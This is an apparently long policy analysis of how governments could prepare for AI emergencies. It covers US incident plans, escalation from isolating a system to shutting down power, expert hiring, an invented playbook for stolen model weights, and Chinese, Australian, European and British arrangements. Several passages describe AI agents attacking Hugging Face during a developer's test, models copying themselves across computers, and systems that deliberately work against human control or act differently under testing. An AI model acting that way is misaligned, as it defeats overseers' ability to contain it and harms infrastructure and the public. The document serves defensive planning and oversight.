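The proposed group resembles the Cyber Response Group, which has brought together senior national security officials since 2016. That group meets regularly, so its members can settle disputes over who does what before a crisis. After the SolarWinds breach of 2020, the government used the group's procedures to set up a second body to coordinate operations. Egan and colleagues cite the 11 September attacks as a warning. The commission that investigated the attacks concluded that the government had the intelligence it needed to anticipate them, but that separate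 agencies each held part of it.

CNAS is trying to fill a gap in the Trump administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan, which improves the flow of information between agencies but has no mechanism for changing policy quickly when a model crosses a dangerous threshold. Under the plan, agencies are also to add AI to CISA's incident response playbooks. Egan and colleagues support this and want the playbooks to define "AI incident", with separate categories for attacks on AI systems, attacks that use AI, and failures or misuse that spread to critical infrastructure.

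The group would also report to Congress, at first every quarter. Each report would cover the state of AI progress, what agencies are doing, the risks that remain, and any new powers the agencies need. Congress could set triggers for a longer report, and some or all of the contents could be classified. Such reports might have helped the Treasury in 2008, when congressional leaders didn't learn how much money it wanted until the financial system was failing. The Treasury could have used a classified report to explain its options to a few committee members months earlier, though the report might still have leaked.

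Egan and colleagues also warn that the United States "cannot afford policies built solely on speculative fears". They worry about overregulation and about public backlash after a disaster. They point out that the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl set back nuclear energy for decades.

President Biden's 2023 reporting order, which President Trump later revoked, shows how an early measure can fail politically. Critics objected that it stretched the Defense Production Act to cover peacetime regulation when there was no urgent need. CNAS thinks a targeted use of the same law would be easier to justify if serious national security risks appeared.

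It therefore recommends preparing a plan for mandatory reporting and testing, to use only if evidence emerges that voluntary arrangements are breaking down. This is sensible, but the trigger is vague. OpenAI told the public about the Hugging Face attack a day after tracing it, and told Australia about a different breach after 84 days. Officials would disagree about whether the second case proved that voluntary reporting had failed or was an isolated lapse. A playbook would have to specify how long a delay, or how many delays, would trigger the mandatory plan.

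Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) set out many of these ideas earlier in a preprint, *AI Emergency Preparedness*. They called for an AI emergency unit, formal plans with "red lines" or "triggers", regular drills and a clearer division of work between agencies. They also pointed out that the National Preparedness Report, a federal review of the country's readiness for disasters, did not mention AI risks.

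Wasil and colleagues were less worried than CNAS about speculation. Their scenarios rest on assumptions that many experts dispute, such as that AI systems could rapidly accelerate AI research. They argue that any plausible threat deserves a plan. That seems right for a plan, which costs little, but not for their proposal that the government place auditors inside AI companies, modelled on the inspectors at nuclear plants. Companies would bear the cost of those auditors whether or not a threat appeared.

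Their cheapest suggestion is a hotline staffed by people who can recognise an AI emergency. In one of their scenarios, some employees fear that their company will let a powerful model carry out its own research, but do not know whom in government to call. With a hotline, they could warn officials before any test or reporting rule did. The hotline would also receive false alarms, so its staff would need a way to check callers' claims without immediately alerting the White House.

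### The plan for a "black" cyberattack

In late November 2026, press reports described American plans for a catastrophic "black" cyberattack. A Greek account, Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *ΗΠΑ* (2026), identifies the document the reports were based on as CISA's *National Cyber Incident Response Plan Update Public Comment Draft* (2024), which had been public for almost two years. Black is the highest level on the draft's severity scale.

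| Level | Expected effect | Response under the draft |
|---|---|---|
| 0, white | Unconfirmed or insignificant incident | Outside the plan |
| 1, green | No wider effects expected | Outside the plan |
| 2, yellow | Possible wider effects | Some of the plan's coordinating groups may meet |
| 3, orange | Measurable harm to national security, public safety or the economy, for example | "Significant" incident, usually with full federal coordination |
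| 4, red | Major consequences | As for level 3 |
| 5, black | Imminent threat to critical infrastructure, stable government or lives | As for level 3 |

The important threshold is therefore orange. The draft has no separate measures for an attack rated black, and CISA describes it as a flexible framework, not a step-by-step procedure.

The draft is clearer about who decides. The agencies in the Cyber Response Group set an incident's severity by consensus, and the National Security Council decides if they disagree. The FBI leads the investigation, CISA leads efforts to help victims, and the director of national intelligence coordinates intelligence. A private company under attack runs its own response. The plan is voluntary for everyone outside the federal government and gives officials no new power over companies.

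A separate law provides money and sets deadlines. If existing resources are not enough, the Secretary of Homeland Security can declare a significant incident, which gives CISA access to a response fund. The declaration ends after 120 days unless the secretary renews it; the AI Kill Switch Act has no comparable end date. For incidents that needed a special coordinating group, the chair of the Cyber Response Group must have a report on the response prepared within 30 days.

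CISA (2024) released the draft on 16 December 2024 and, after an extension, took comments until 14 February 2025. The agency's web page, *The National Cyber Incident Response Plan (NCIRP)*, offers only the draft and the 2016 original. So the 2016 plan, which CNAS used as its example of a neglected document, apparently remains in force after ten years.

The main text of the draft contains no provisions specific to AI. An attack by an AI agent would still qualify as a cyber incident, because the definition depends on what happens to computers and data, not on who or what is responsible. But the planned response is designed for an attacker whom the FBI can identify, disrupt and perhaps prosecute. The July attack came from a test at OpenAI, and the most useful step was for OpenAI to stop its agents. The draft includes a role for "relevant vendors" but none for a developer that is the cause of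 the incident, the main witness and the party best able to end it.

CISA's newer strategy, published in October 2026, includes coordinating work to secure "superintelligence" and modernising the agency's planning and exercises, according to Help Net Security's *CISA lays out plan to push cyber adversaries out of US critical infrastructure* (2026). CISA has 180 days to submit an implementation plan, which would be a good time to finish the cyber incident plan and add AI to it.

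### Loss of control: when to escalate, and how far

A cyber plan can borrow an existing severity scale. But in their July 2025 report for RAND, a research organisation that often works for the US government, Somani and colleagues found no clear threshold at which a loss of control over AI should trigger an emergency response. They also found that AI companies' safety frameworks differed on how to escalate a warning.

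They attribute the problem to the difficulty of detecting a loss of control. Experts disagree about which capabilities could lead to one and which warning signs are best. Most of the evidence comes from developers' own tests and monitoring, with little independent checking, and a model may behave differently in a test than in use. People can also run and modify openly released models without being monitored.

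Containment depends on solving these problems early, because ordinary defences such as firewalls may be useless once a system controls significant resources. Somani and colleagues recommend that governments and developers agree on a definition and detection criteria, that governments track computing resources, and that developers write and practise escalation protocols.

In a May 2026 paper, Gruetzemacher asks what a government should do once it knows that an AI system is out of control. He leaves aside detection and verification, the main problem in RAND's work. His answer depends on whether the loss of control is adversarial or accidental.

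In an adversarial case, a system deliberately works against human control and adapts to whatever responders do. Gruetzemacher recommends a planned series of escalating measures, each requiring authorisation. In an accidental case, no person or system is trying to defeat the response. A group of AI agents might, for example, compete for electricity or money faster than people can intervene. For these cases, he recommends automatic circuit-breakers that reset quickly, like the rules that halt trading on a stock exchange or the emergency shutdown of a reactor.

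| Class | Adversarial | Accidental |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Closer monitoring, isolating particular systems, using other AI systems against the rogue one | Automatic kill switches, isolated environments, points where a person must approve |
| 1 | Splitting up or shutting down networks, denying computing power, international response | Shutdowns ordered by regulators, national network separation, emergency limits on computing |
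| 2 | Shutting down critical infrastructure, including power | Shutdowns coordinated across several countries |

Gruetzemacher thinks governments could introduce circuit-breakers now with little political opposition. This is true of class 0, where a developer can install a kill switch in its own systems. It is much less convincing for class 1, because companies and the public would object to an automatic system that could split the national network.

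Harm from the response grows quickly with the class. Gruetzemacher accepts "catastrophic collateral damage" in class 2 to prevent an existential outcome. He warns that losing digital infrastructure could cause a supply-chain catastrophe and that losing power could affect life-support equipment for billions of people. He also cites a RAND study of global options that include shutting down the internet and setting off high-altitude electromagnetic pulses, which can disable electronics over a wide area.

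The threshold model from the first section can show how sure a government should be of the threat before using each class of response. Suppose again that the loss is $L = 100$, and that acting now averts 80 percent of it while acting later averts none. The costs are invented.

| Response | Cost | Minimum probability that the threat is real |
|---|---|---|
| Class 0: isolate one system | 1 | 1% |
| Class 1: shut down a regional network | 20 | 20% |
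| Class 2: shut down the power supply | 60 | 43% |
| Class 2, after investment in backups | 30 | 27% |

The last row contains one of Gruetzemacher's better arguments. He wants governments to invest in food supplies, medicines and backup power so that a shutdown would hurt people less. Leaders are more likely to order a necessary shutdown if they expect the harm to be manageable. That willingness helps if the threat is real, but a prepared country would also act on weaker evidence.

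The model also shows a danger in his focus on extreme cases. If the threatened loss is ten times as large, the probability needed to justify shutting down the power supply falls from 43 to 7 percent. Anyone who believes that human extinction is at stake can justify almost any measure on weak evidence, so the estimate of the loss needs as much scrutiny as the estimate of the probability. Gruetzemacher argues that the response should still work even if detection and verification work poorly. That is reasonable for a minor, reversible step like isolating one system, but not for a national blackout.

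His two tracks also require officials to know which kind of incident they face. When Hugging Face disclosed the July attack, it had not yet been traced to OpenAI's agents, and it was even harder to tell whether the agents were deliberately evading control. A combined plan might begin with class 0 measures from both columns, because they take few resources and are useful in either case. It would then state what evidence would move officials to class 1, who has to confirm it, and how long they have. This would supply the threshold that Somani and colleagues found missing, at least for the first step up.

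### Bringing in experts within days

Most of the people who could assess that evidence do not work for the government. *Building AI Surge Capacity*, a report available from LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, estimates that the government would need outside experts within days or weeks of a crisis. Even the government's faster hiring routes usually take three to six months. A basic security clearance typically takes several months, and the highest level can take more than a year.

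The report examines three promising hiring routes, each with a drawback:

- Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, agencies can borrow staff and share the cost with the lending organisation, but not if it is a for-profit company. This excludes the frontier developers.
- Agencies can appoint experts and consultants from the private sector, but these people may not do work that regular employees already do.
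- "Schedule A" appointments allow a wider range of work but no cost-sharing, and government pay is far below what AI companies offer.

Many AI experts in the United States also cannot get a clearance because they are not citizens. Others own shares or options in AI companies, which would create a conflict of interest, and most would not sell them for a few weeks of public service.

The most ambitious of the report's six recommendations is a national AI reserve corps. Its members would get clearances in advance, train together, and have job protection similar to that of military reservists. A simpler option is to put crisis clauses in existing contracts and pay some experts a retainer so they can start at once. According to the report, the reserve corps is the only measure that might be enough by itself.

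The June dispute with Anthropic suggests that the government may not always need to hire experts to get their help, since the company sent senior technical staff to Washington without anyone appointing them. But a developer's own staff cannot be the ones to judge whether its model is dangerous. In June officials needed someone with no stake in the result who could repeat Amazon's test on other models. A reserve corps would have the same conflict of interest if most of its members worked for the developer or its competitors, which is a reason to recruit heavily from universities, national laboratories and non-profits.

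A plan should also assume that companies may refuse to release staff. A developer needs its best security staff most during a theft or an escape, and so do other companies that fear they are next. Agencies could prepare by listing the specific tasks they need outsiders for. Reading a developer's logs and testing a model's cyber abilities require different people, so a general call for "AI experts" would waste the first day.

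### A playbook page: theft of a model with strong cyber capabilities

The page below is an invented example, not an official document, and its hours and time limits are suggestions. In its scenario, a foreign intelligence service has, or may have, copied the weights of an unreleased model that finds and exploits software flaws better than nearly all human experts.

**First signs.** Any of these should start the clock:

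- a large, unexplained transfer from servers that hold the weights;
- use of a decoy file that no legitimate employee would open;
- an intelligence report that a foreign service has the model;
- attacks that resemble what the model did in the developer's tests.

**Confirmation.** The developer preserves its logs. The FBI and the NSA examine them to determine whether a complete copy left the network and whether the thief could run it, since an encrypted file is useless without the key. CAISSI checks whether publicly available models can already do the same things as the stolen one. Within 24 hours the three agencies estimate the probability that the thief has a working copy, a kind of figure President Ford never got in 1976. They give their reasons and update the estimate every day.

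**Notification.**

| Time after the first sign | Who tells whom |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | The developer tells CISA and the FBI |
| 4 hours | CISA tells the NSA, CAISSI and the Cyber Response Group |
| 8 hours | The group tells the National Security Council and warns other frontier developers, which the same intruder may be attacking |
| 24 hours | Officials brief the relevant committee leaders in Congress, close allies and operators of critical infrastructure |

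The weakest step is the first call, in which the developer alerts the government. The federal practices of October 2026 are voluntary, and California's law counts a theft of model weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. Until that changes, the government would need a written agreement with each developer to require the call.

**Measures.** The colours are those of CISA's severity scale.

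| Situation | Measures | Legal basis | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft suspected (yellow) | Isolate the affected servers; search other developers' networks for the same intruder | Consent of the companies; ordinary FBI investigation | Lost working time; rumours that may alert the thief |
| Theft confirmed, no sign of use (orange) | Let trusted defenders use the developer's own copy to find flaws; patch federal systems first; ask cloud companies about suspicious customers | Consent; CISA emergency directive; Defense Production Act for information, if its powers are in force | More people can reach a dangerous model; hurried patches break some systems |
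| Attacks under way, or weights published (red or black) | Disconnect exposed federal systems; move essential services to backups; block the thief's access to American cloud computers | CISA emergency directive; consent of private operators; emergency economic powers | Services stop; innocent foreign customers lose access; the other state may retaliate |

**End.** A disconnected system goes back online when its owner has patched and checked it. Extra access for defenders lapses after 30 days, and restrictions on cloud customers after 60, unless the National Security Council renews them based on new evidence. The whole response ends when operators have fixed an agreed share of the flaws that the stolen model can find, or when public models can do as much as it can. Recovering the weights cannot be a condition for ending the response, because the thief can always keep a copy.

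The page omits the most obvious measure, which is to suspend the developer's model as Commerce did in June. A suspension would not affect the thief's copy and would take a useful tool away from defenders. The developer might still have to take some servers offline to contain the breach if the intruder still had access to them. Writing the page in advance helps because officials who first thought about the problem on the day of a theft might repeat the measure they had used before.

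The laws fit this scenario better than they fit the dispute over Fable. A theft by a foreign intelligence service plainly meets the foreign-origin condition of the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. The Commerce Department has proposed a rule under that Act that would require cloud companies to verify foreign customers' identities. But a thief can use its own computers or rent them in another country, so blocking its access to American cloud services would probably only slow it down.

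CISA's directives are weaker than the table might suggest. They do not cover military and intelligence systems or independent agencies, and they must use "the least intrusive means possible" for the "shortest period practicable". CISA publishes its directives and encourages others to follow them, but they would only be advice for most of the systems that matter to the public, such as those run by private hospitals and power companies.

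Confirmation is still the hardest part. Logs may show that a large file left the network but not whether the file was complete. The page therefore allows low-risk measures on suspicion and riskier ones only later. Searching other developers' networks does little harm if the alarm is false. Giving hundreds of outsiders access to an unreleased model is a larger step, and doing so on a false alarm could cause the leak that officials fear.

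### What exercises can test

Officials could find some mistakes in such a page by trying to use it. Egan and colleagues recommend regular tabletop exercises with people from government, companies and non-profit organisations. CISA has run two with industry, both in 2024. In June, more than 50 AI specialists met at a Microsoft office in Reston, Virginia, for a four-hour exercise about a security incident involving an AI system. In September, the company Scale AI hosted the second exercise in San Francisco, where participants dealt with an attack on an AI system in the financial sector.

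Both exercises contributed to CISA's AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook of January 2025, which deals mainly with how companies and the government share information about "AI cybersecurity incidents." Egan and colleagues consider its definition of that term a starting point and want a broader one. The definition may be narrow partly because the AI system was the thing that needed protecting in both exercises, so participants had little reason to consider how they would respond if an AI system were the attacker.

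RAND uses a different format, "The Day After", which it developed in the 1990s for nuclear and cyber crises and has since applied to advanced AI. Participants first deal with a crisis set in the future, then return to the present and discuss what the government should do now to be in a better position. The second step suits contingency planning well because it turns participants' frustrations during the game into a list of missing powers, people and agreements. The list still depends on the crisis the designers chose.

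In a quick exercise on the stolen model, the organisers could ring the number on the page to see who answers, or ask the lawyers to produce an emergency directive within two hours. They could also ask CAISSI to name the three people who would compare the model with public ones, and check whether all three have clearances. Finding that one does not would be useful even if no model is ever stolen.

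An exercise's starting point limits which decisions participants can practise. Exercise Cygnus began too late for anyone to practise stopping the pandemic. An AI exercise that opens with a confirmed theft would also leave out the hardest decision. It would be better to start with an ambiguous log entry and introduce further evidence slowly, some of it contradictory.

Some of the scenarios should also turn out to be false alarms. In most exercises the threat is real, because otherwise there would be little to do, and people who play many of them may learn that an alarm is always a reason to act. In the first section's example, an unprepared official acting right at the threshold would usually be facing a false alarm. Organisers could run the same opening with several groups, make the theft real for only some of them, and record what each group did before it learned whether the theft was real.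 This would give a rough measure of whether a playbook makes officials act too soon.

Even a good exercise cannot show how likely the scenario is, or whether a technical measure would work. The organisers decide, for example, whether cutting off a data centre stops the model. Participants know that nobody will die, sue them or lose money because of their choices, so a minister who approves a shutdown in an exercise may hesitate in a real emergency when a hospital calls. An agency that performs well may have tested only its best people, on a date everyone knew in advance.

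Follow-up on an exercise's lessons is easier to measure. More than three years after Exercise Cygnus, Britain had not completed 14 of the 22 lessons. Wasil and colleagues want agencies to revise their plans after each drill, and CISA's draft calls for regular tests and updates on a predictable cycle. Neither will do much unless each correction has a named official and a deadline. The next exercise on the stolen-model scenario could begin by checking whether the people who lacked clearances last time now have them.

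## National emergency plans that cover AI: China, Australia and others

China's national emergency plan has covered AI since February 2025, when the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council, the country's cabinet, replaced a plan from 2005 with a new National Emergency Response Plan. The new plan lists "artificial intelligence security" among the areas that need "mass monitoring and prevention", along with earthquakes and infectious diseases, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*. Two months later, President Xi Jinping called for systems of technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response for AI.

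### China's plan, law and guide

The listing commits the government to less than it may seem. The plan sorts emergencies into natural disasters, accidents, public health events and social security events, which include terrorism and financial shocks. The long list of hazards under these headings, as printed by Zhengzhou Daily (2025), does not include AI. Network and data security incidents count as accidents, along with fires and nuclear accidents, so an attack by an AI agent would probably be classed as one. An epidemic that someone started with a model's help would be a public health event. Under the plan, officials should expect events that cross categories, but someone would still have to decide early who leads the response.

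China's revised Emergency Response Law took effect on 1 November 2024 (Wei, 2024, *Emergency Response Law (Revision)*). It sets out four phases of emergency work. Officials first try to prevent emergencies and prepare for them, then watch for signs of one and issue warnings, then respond and rescue people, and finally repair the damage. Article 3 also divides natural disasters, accidents and public health events into four grades of severity. The State Council, or a department it chooses, defines each grade.

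TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, has applied the same four phases to generative AI. It published a draft emergency guide in December 2024, took comments for two weeks and issued the final version in September 2025. The guide is for AI service providers and the departments that respond to incidents, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee adopted guide on generated AI service security* (2025).

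A company following the guide first puts an incident into one of ten categories, such as a data leak, a cyberattack or tampering with a model. It then assigns one of four grades, which in the draft were particularly severe, severe, moderate and general (Digital Policy Alert, 2024). The grade depends on how important the affected services and data are, how much business is lost and how much harm society suffers. Under the guide, companies should prepare before an incident, monitor their models' inputs and outputs automatically, act quickly when something goes wrong, and assess their own response afterwards.

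These grades mostly measure damage, so a model that had copied itself to another company's computers but hadn't yet harmed anyone might get a low grade. Gomez and colleagues found the same weakness in Western reporting rules. The guide also covers many ordinary incidents. Trivium China's *TC260 releases genAI content control standard* (2025) treats the guide mainly as a tool for controlling content, but notes that it also covers cyberattacks.

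### What is binding, and what China has used

| Document | Status | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency Response Law, revised 2024 | Law | The four phases and the severity grades |
| National Emergency Response Plan, 2025 | Official instruction that regions and departments must carry out | AI as an area to monitor |
| Interim Measures for generative AI, 2023 | Regulation | Registration and a security assessment before launch, for services that can sway public opinion |
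| Cybersecurity Law, amended 2025 | Law | Provisions on monitoring and assessing AI risks |
| Standard GB/T 45654-2025 | Recommended standard | Tests for 31 risks; a plan for security emergencies |
| TC260 emergency guide, 2025 | Guidance | Incident categories, grades and response steps |

The line between binding rules and guidance is blurred in practice. The standard took effect in November 2025, according to a translation of the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025). It is formally only recommended, but it turns the general aims of the 2023 regulation into specific tests, so a company that wants its service registered has a strong reason to follow it. The emergency guide has less force. According to another guide in the same TC260 series, the series is meant to publicise standards and offer practical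 guidance.

Chinese officials have used the four-phase system in natural disasters, serious accidents and epidemics. The best-documented AI case is much smaller. In early 2026 many Chinese companies and local governments adopted OpenClaw, an openly available AI agent that can act on a user's computer. The national computer emergency team warned that OpenClaw might misinterpret an instruction and delete emails or important business data. Regulators moved quickly to restrict its use in government agencies and state-owned companies, and an industry alliance told organisations to monitor agents in real time and shut down any that misbehaved.

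This shows that China can issue a warning and limit the state's own use of a product, but not whether officials could stop a model that was already spreading or one whose developer disagreed with them. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* recommends regular tabletop exercises but does not describe any that Chinese agencies have held with an AI scenario.

China is also promoting its approach abroad. In August 2026 its industry ministry and other contributors submitted a draft on managing generative AI incidents to the International Telecommunication Union, the UN body for telecoms standards (ITU's *2nd Revised baseline text for X.sim-genAI Guidelines for security incident management* (2026)).

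### Adding capability thresholds

China's leaders talk about catastrophes, but the country's existing rules mainly address harmful content and ordinary security problems. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, written mostly by researchers at Chinese universities, proposes closing this gap by requiring "frontier safety policies", in which a developer commits in advance to test for dangerous capabilities and to apply particular safeguards if a model reaches a threshold. The proposal is aimed at emergencies that would cause at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars of damage.

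Their proposal builds on the registration procedure that companies already follow. Before offering a model to the public, a provider must show documents on its training data, data labelling and monitoring plans, and the model must pass an assessment for the 31 risks. The researchers would add a safety policy to the documents and tests for catastrophic risks to the assessment, and make registration depend on both.

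A threshold for biological weapons might work as follows. The scores and exact sequence are invented, but the main steps come from the proposal and from a framework that the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, published in July 2025.

1. **Draw the lines.** The developer decides that no model may substantially lower the barriers to obtaining or spreading a harmful biological agent. This is the red line. A yellow line below it serves as an early warning.
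2. **Test the model.** It answers questions from biology benchmarks. The developer then runs an uplift study, which compares what novices can do with the model and with other tools. Suppose they complete 20 percent of a set of harmless substitute tasks with a search engine and 35 percent with the model. If the yellow line is a gain of 10 percentage points and the red line a gain of 30, the model has crossed only the yellow one.
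3. **Apply the safeguards.** The policy already specifies stricter filters, checks on who may use the model, and better protection for its weights.
4. **Test again and register.** The developer repeats the study with the safeguards in place and sends both results to the regulator, which decides whether to register the service.
5. **Keep watching.** After launch the developer looks for suspicious requests and retests the model at set intervals.

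If the gain had been 40 points, the developer would have held back the release and perhaps stopped further development, and the regulator could have refused registration. The first two phases of the emergency law would then have served their purpose without an emergency occurring.

Real test results often don't show clearly whether a model has reached a threshold. In May 2025 Anthropic switched on stronger protections for Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had reached one. A Chinese policy would need a similar rule for doubtful cases, or a developer could treat an inconclusive test as a pass.

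The researchers leave open whether the state or the developer should set the thresholds. Thresholds set by the state may become rigid, while each developer has an incentive to set them just above the level its next model will reach and to report as little as possible. Voluntary policies have a discouraging record. None of the three Chinese companies that promised at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul to publish a safety framework has done so, and only three of 13 Chinese developers in a Concordia AI survey had published risk evaluation results. Developers can also change policies they have published, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it dropped its commitment to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate.

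Thresholds also work only for dangers that people have anticipated and can measure, as the researchers acknowledge. The proposal does little for the response and recovery phases.

Registration happens just before a public launch, so it can also miss accidents during development, a gap the researchers do not discuss. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running an unreleased model inside their developer's own test. A Chinese company could have the same kind of accident months before it applied to register. Requiring the tests at fixed points during training, and before a model gets access to tools, would cover more of the danger, but regulators would then need to know about models that companies prefer to keep secret.

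### The case for an Australian plan

Australia's National AI Plan, released in December 2025, says the government will handle AI incidents through its existing crisis management framework. In an article republished by Open Forum as *Australia needs an AI crisis plan*, Emily Grundy and Greg Sadler of the charity Good Ancestors argue that this is not enough and that AI should be a separate category in the framework, with its own plan.

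The framework gives each type of hazard a lead minister, a coordinating department and usually a national plan. The type closest to AI is a cyber incident, defined as one that affects the "confidentiality, integrity or availability" of systems or data. The cybersecurity minister leads the response, and the Department of Home Affairs coordinates it. But a model that coaches someone through making a biological weapon has not breached any system, so officials who treated that as a cyber incident would contact the wrong people and use the wrong plan.

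The objection applies to only some scenarios. When an AI agent breaks into a company's servers, as happened at Hugging Face, the cyber definition fits well, and the cyber plan would be a reasonable place to start. A separate AI category could slow the response if officials first had to settle whether the intruder was a person or a model. Baroness Hallett's inquiry into COVID-19 also recommended that Britain stop relying on a single lead department for each type of emergency. A short AI supplement to the cyber and health plans might solve most of the problem if it names who takes over when neither plan fits.

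Under Grundy and Sadler's proposal, the National Coordination Mechanism, which already brings operators of critical infrastructure together in a crisis, would convene the response. The AI plan would add developers, data centre operators and safety experts, most of whom have never dealt with Australia's emergency agencies. Grundy and Sadler recommend that they meet beforehand through existing forums for infrastructure owners.

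The plan would need agreed decision steps for several measures:

- restricting who can use a model, or changing its settings;
- pausing an AI service or returning it to an earlier version;
- isolating the affected systems;
- asking computing providers to act.

For each measure, officials would need to know who can authorise it and which essential services depend on the system. Grundy and Sadler also want the government to review its critical infrastructure law, which does not treat advanced AI computing as a distinct source of risk. Otherwise, officials might find the right data centre but have no clear power to direct it.

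Australia's response is harder because the models, the companies and much of the equipment are overseas. Australia can tell a local hospital to stop using a model, but it cannot easily make an American developer change the model or hand over its logs. Grundy and Sadler therefore want the defence and foreign ministries to prepare lines of communication, especially with the United States. They also want national exercises to include AI incidents that spread across several sectors.

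Events later in 2026 support the article on this point. OpenAI took 84 days to tell Australia about one breach. A contact number in Canberra would have helped only if the company had used it, so Australia would need notification agreements with developers or a law requiring prompt reports. An Australian plan should also cover the sudden loss of a foreign model as well as its misuse. The article does not include sudden loss, but the American order against Anthropic in June is a reason to add it.

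### European powers and British testing

The European Union has given officials more power over AI companies than Australia has. Its AI Act imposes extra duties on providers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk", including reporting serious incidents. Providers can comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Those that do not sign it must show that they meet the duties by other means.

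Under the Code, a provider has two days to report an incident that seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure, and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. A report is not an admission of wrongdoing. The deadlines are much shorter than the 15 days in California's law and the AI Kill Switch Act. Two days is still a long time during an attack, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face for about that long.

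The Code also asks providers to define at least one capability level that no current model has reached, and to estimate when their models might surpass it. Such forecasts will often be wrong, but they could give officials months to prepare, which an incident report cannot do.

Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. Under Article 93 of the Act, where it finds this "necessary and appropriate", it can request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A provider that ignores the request can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. American officials had no standing authority of this kind in June. The power applies to the model itself, so the Commission does not have to present a safety problem as an export problem.

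It is less suited to the first hours of an emergency. The Commission can evaluate a model and hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider before making a request, but both take time, and a fine comes later still. Recalling a model does not remove copies of its weights that people have already downloaded, and it does not help with a model that a developer is still testing and has never put on the market. In those cases the Union would depend on police, cybersecurity agencies and the member states where the computers are.

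Britain is strongest in testing. In December 2025, its AI Security Institute published research on more than 30 frontier systems, so ministers could quickly find people able to judge a claim about a dangerous model. But the institute cannot order a company to withdraw a model.

The Civil Contingencies Act lets British ministers make emergency regulations when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare or security and existing law is not enough. They could probably use it to make a British data centre disconnect a customer. Parliament has to approve the regulations within seven days, and they lapse within 30. These limits would satisfy many critics of emergency powers, but officials would have to write the measures during the crisis unless they had drafted them beforehand, as they did for the Coronavirus Act.

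### Counting plans in 24 countries

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (November 2026) is a rare attempt to compare such arrangements across countries. Researchers, mainly from Chinese institutions, examined public documents from 24 countries, 13 of them high-income, up to 31 August 2026. They graded each country on 22 indicators, from S (highest) to D.

One indicator covers emergency response. The researchers looked for six things: an emergency plan or procedure that covers AI, coordination between agencies, exercises with AI scenarios, responses to real AI incidents, reviews afterwards, and records of recovery. Exercises and responses had to date from 2024 or later.

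| Grade | What a country needs |
|---|---|
| S | A plan and a review; coordination or recovery; an exercise or a real response |
| A | A plan; coordination, a review or recovery; an exercise or a real response |
| B | A plan; coordination, an exercise or a real response |
| C | A plan, an exercise or a real response |
| D | None of these three |

The study classes grades S and A as "relatively stable arrangements". It reports that around 40 percent of countries reached these grades for emergency response, which works out to ten countries based on its totals. By the same calculation, 13 countries reached them for coordination and regulation across agencies in general.

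| Arrangement | Countries with grade S or A, out of 24 |
|---|---|
| Monitoring of risk signals | 16 |
| Coordination and regulation across agencies | 13 |
| Emergency response | 10 |
| Cross-border information and joint exercises | 7 |
| Reporting of incidents and near-misses | 6 |

At least ten countries therefore had a plan or procedure that covered AI by the end of August. Grundy and Sadler wrote that China was the only country with a national plan for an AI crisis. Both may be right, because the study also counts narrower procedures, such as a cybersecurity agency's. The low count for incident reporting is more worrying than the count for plans, because a government cannot activate even a good plan if nobody tells officials what has happened.

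Countries earn grades for documents and recorded activity, which are easier to check than quality. A country that has responded to a real incident and reviewed it can get an S without holding an exercise. Countries with more AI incidents have more chances to qualify this way, so a safer country could score worse. The criteria also don't require the person named in a plan to have the legal power, staff or technical advice to carry it out.

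Public documents also leave out secret plans. This method would have missed the American presidential orders prepared for nuclear war, and some governments may keep AI plans equally secret. The researchers acknowledge that failing to find an arrangement does not prove it doesn't exist, and that countries differ in how much they publish, so they give no overall scores or rankings.

A good grade can also mislead. Britain would have earned at least an A in 2019 if the same criteria had been applied to pandemics, because of its influenza strategy, its readiness board and Exercise Cygnus.

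## Treaties drafted before a crisis

A national plan cannot oblige another country to shut down a model or hand over its logs; that takes an international agreement. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026) argues that rival states are unlikely to reach one until something goes badly wrong. The paper, written for Chatham House, a British institute for international affairs, recommends preparing treaty texts, red lines and communication channels now, so that negotiators do not have to start from nothing after a crisis.

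The argument starts from what governments currently want. The United States has little reason to constrain its AI industry by treaty when it can regulate at home. China will not accept inspections that give outsiders access to model weights and training. Smaller powers mostly want investment and access to the technology. A crisis could change these calculations by making inaction more damaging and by letting leaders override the people who normally block agreements. But the opportunity is short, because attention fades and interest groups reorganize. Wilkinson and colleagues call their approach "second-best" and would prefer governments to agree before a crisis.

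### What a ready-made text needs

Wilkinson and colleagues set three requirements for a treaty drafted before a crisis. It needs a fixed core, in which states settle the scope, the main obligations, the wording and, in general terms, how to handle compliance. The rest should be modular, so that negotiators can pick the parts that suit the crisis and amend them later. States should also be ready to enforce the agreement through existing bodies, with or without new ones.

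The core of a hypothetical AI treaty might require each state to name a contact office, preserve evidence, and warn other states within 24 hours when an AI system on its territory causes serious harm abroad. The modules below are also hypothetical.

| Module | Extra duty | Existing international body |
|---|---|---|
| AI trading systems set off a financial crisis | Share data on exposed banks | Financial Stability Board |
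| Someone makes a pathogen with a model's help | Share samples and the relevant logs | World Health Organization (WHO) |
| A model copies itself across borders | Find and disconnect the computers running it | None with the power to order this |

The third requirement is hardest to meet in a loss-of-control emergency, when speed may matter most. Wilkinson and colleagues suggest that the international network of AI safety institutes could host rapid-response teams. Those teams could diagnose the problem, but someone else would have to order a cloud company to act.

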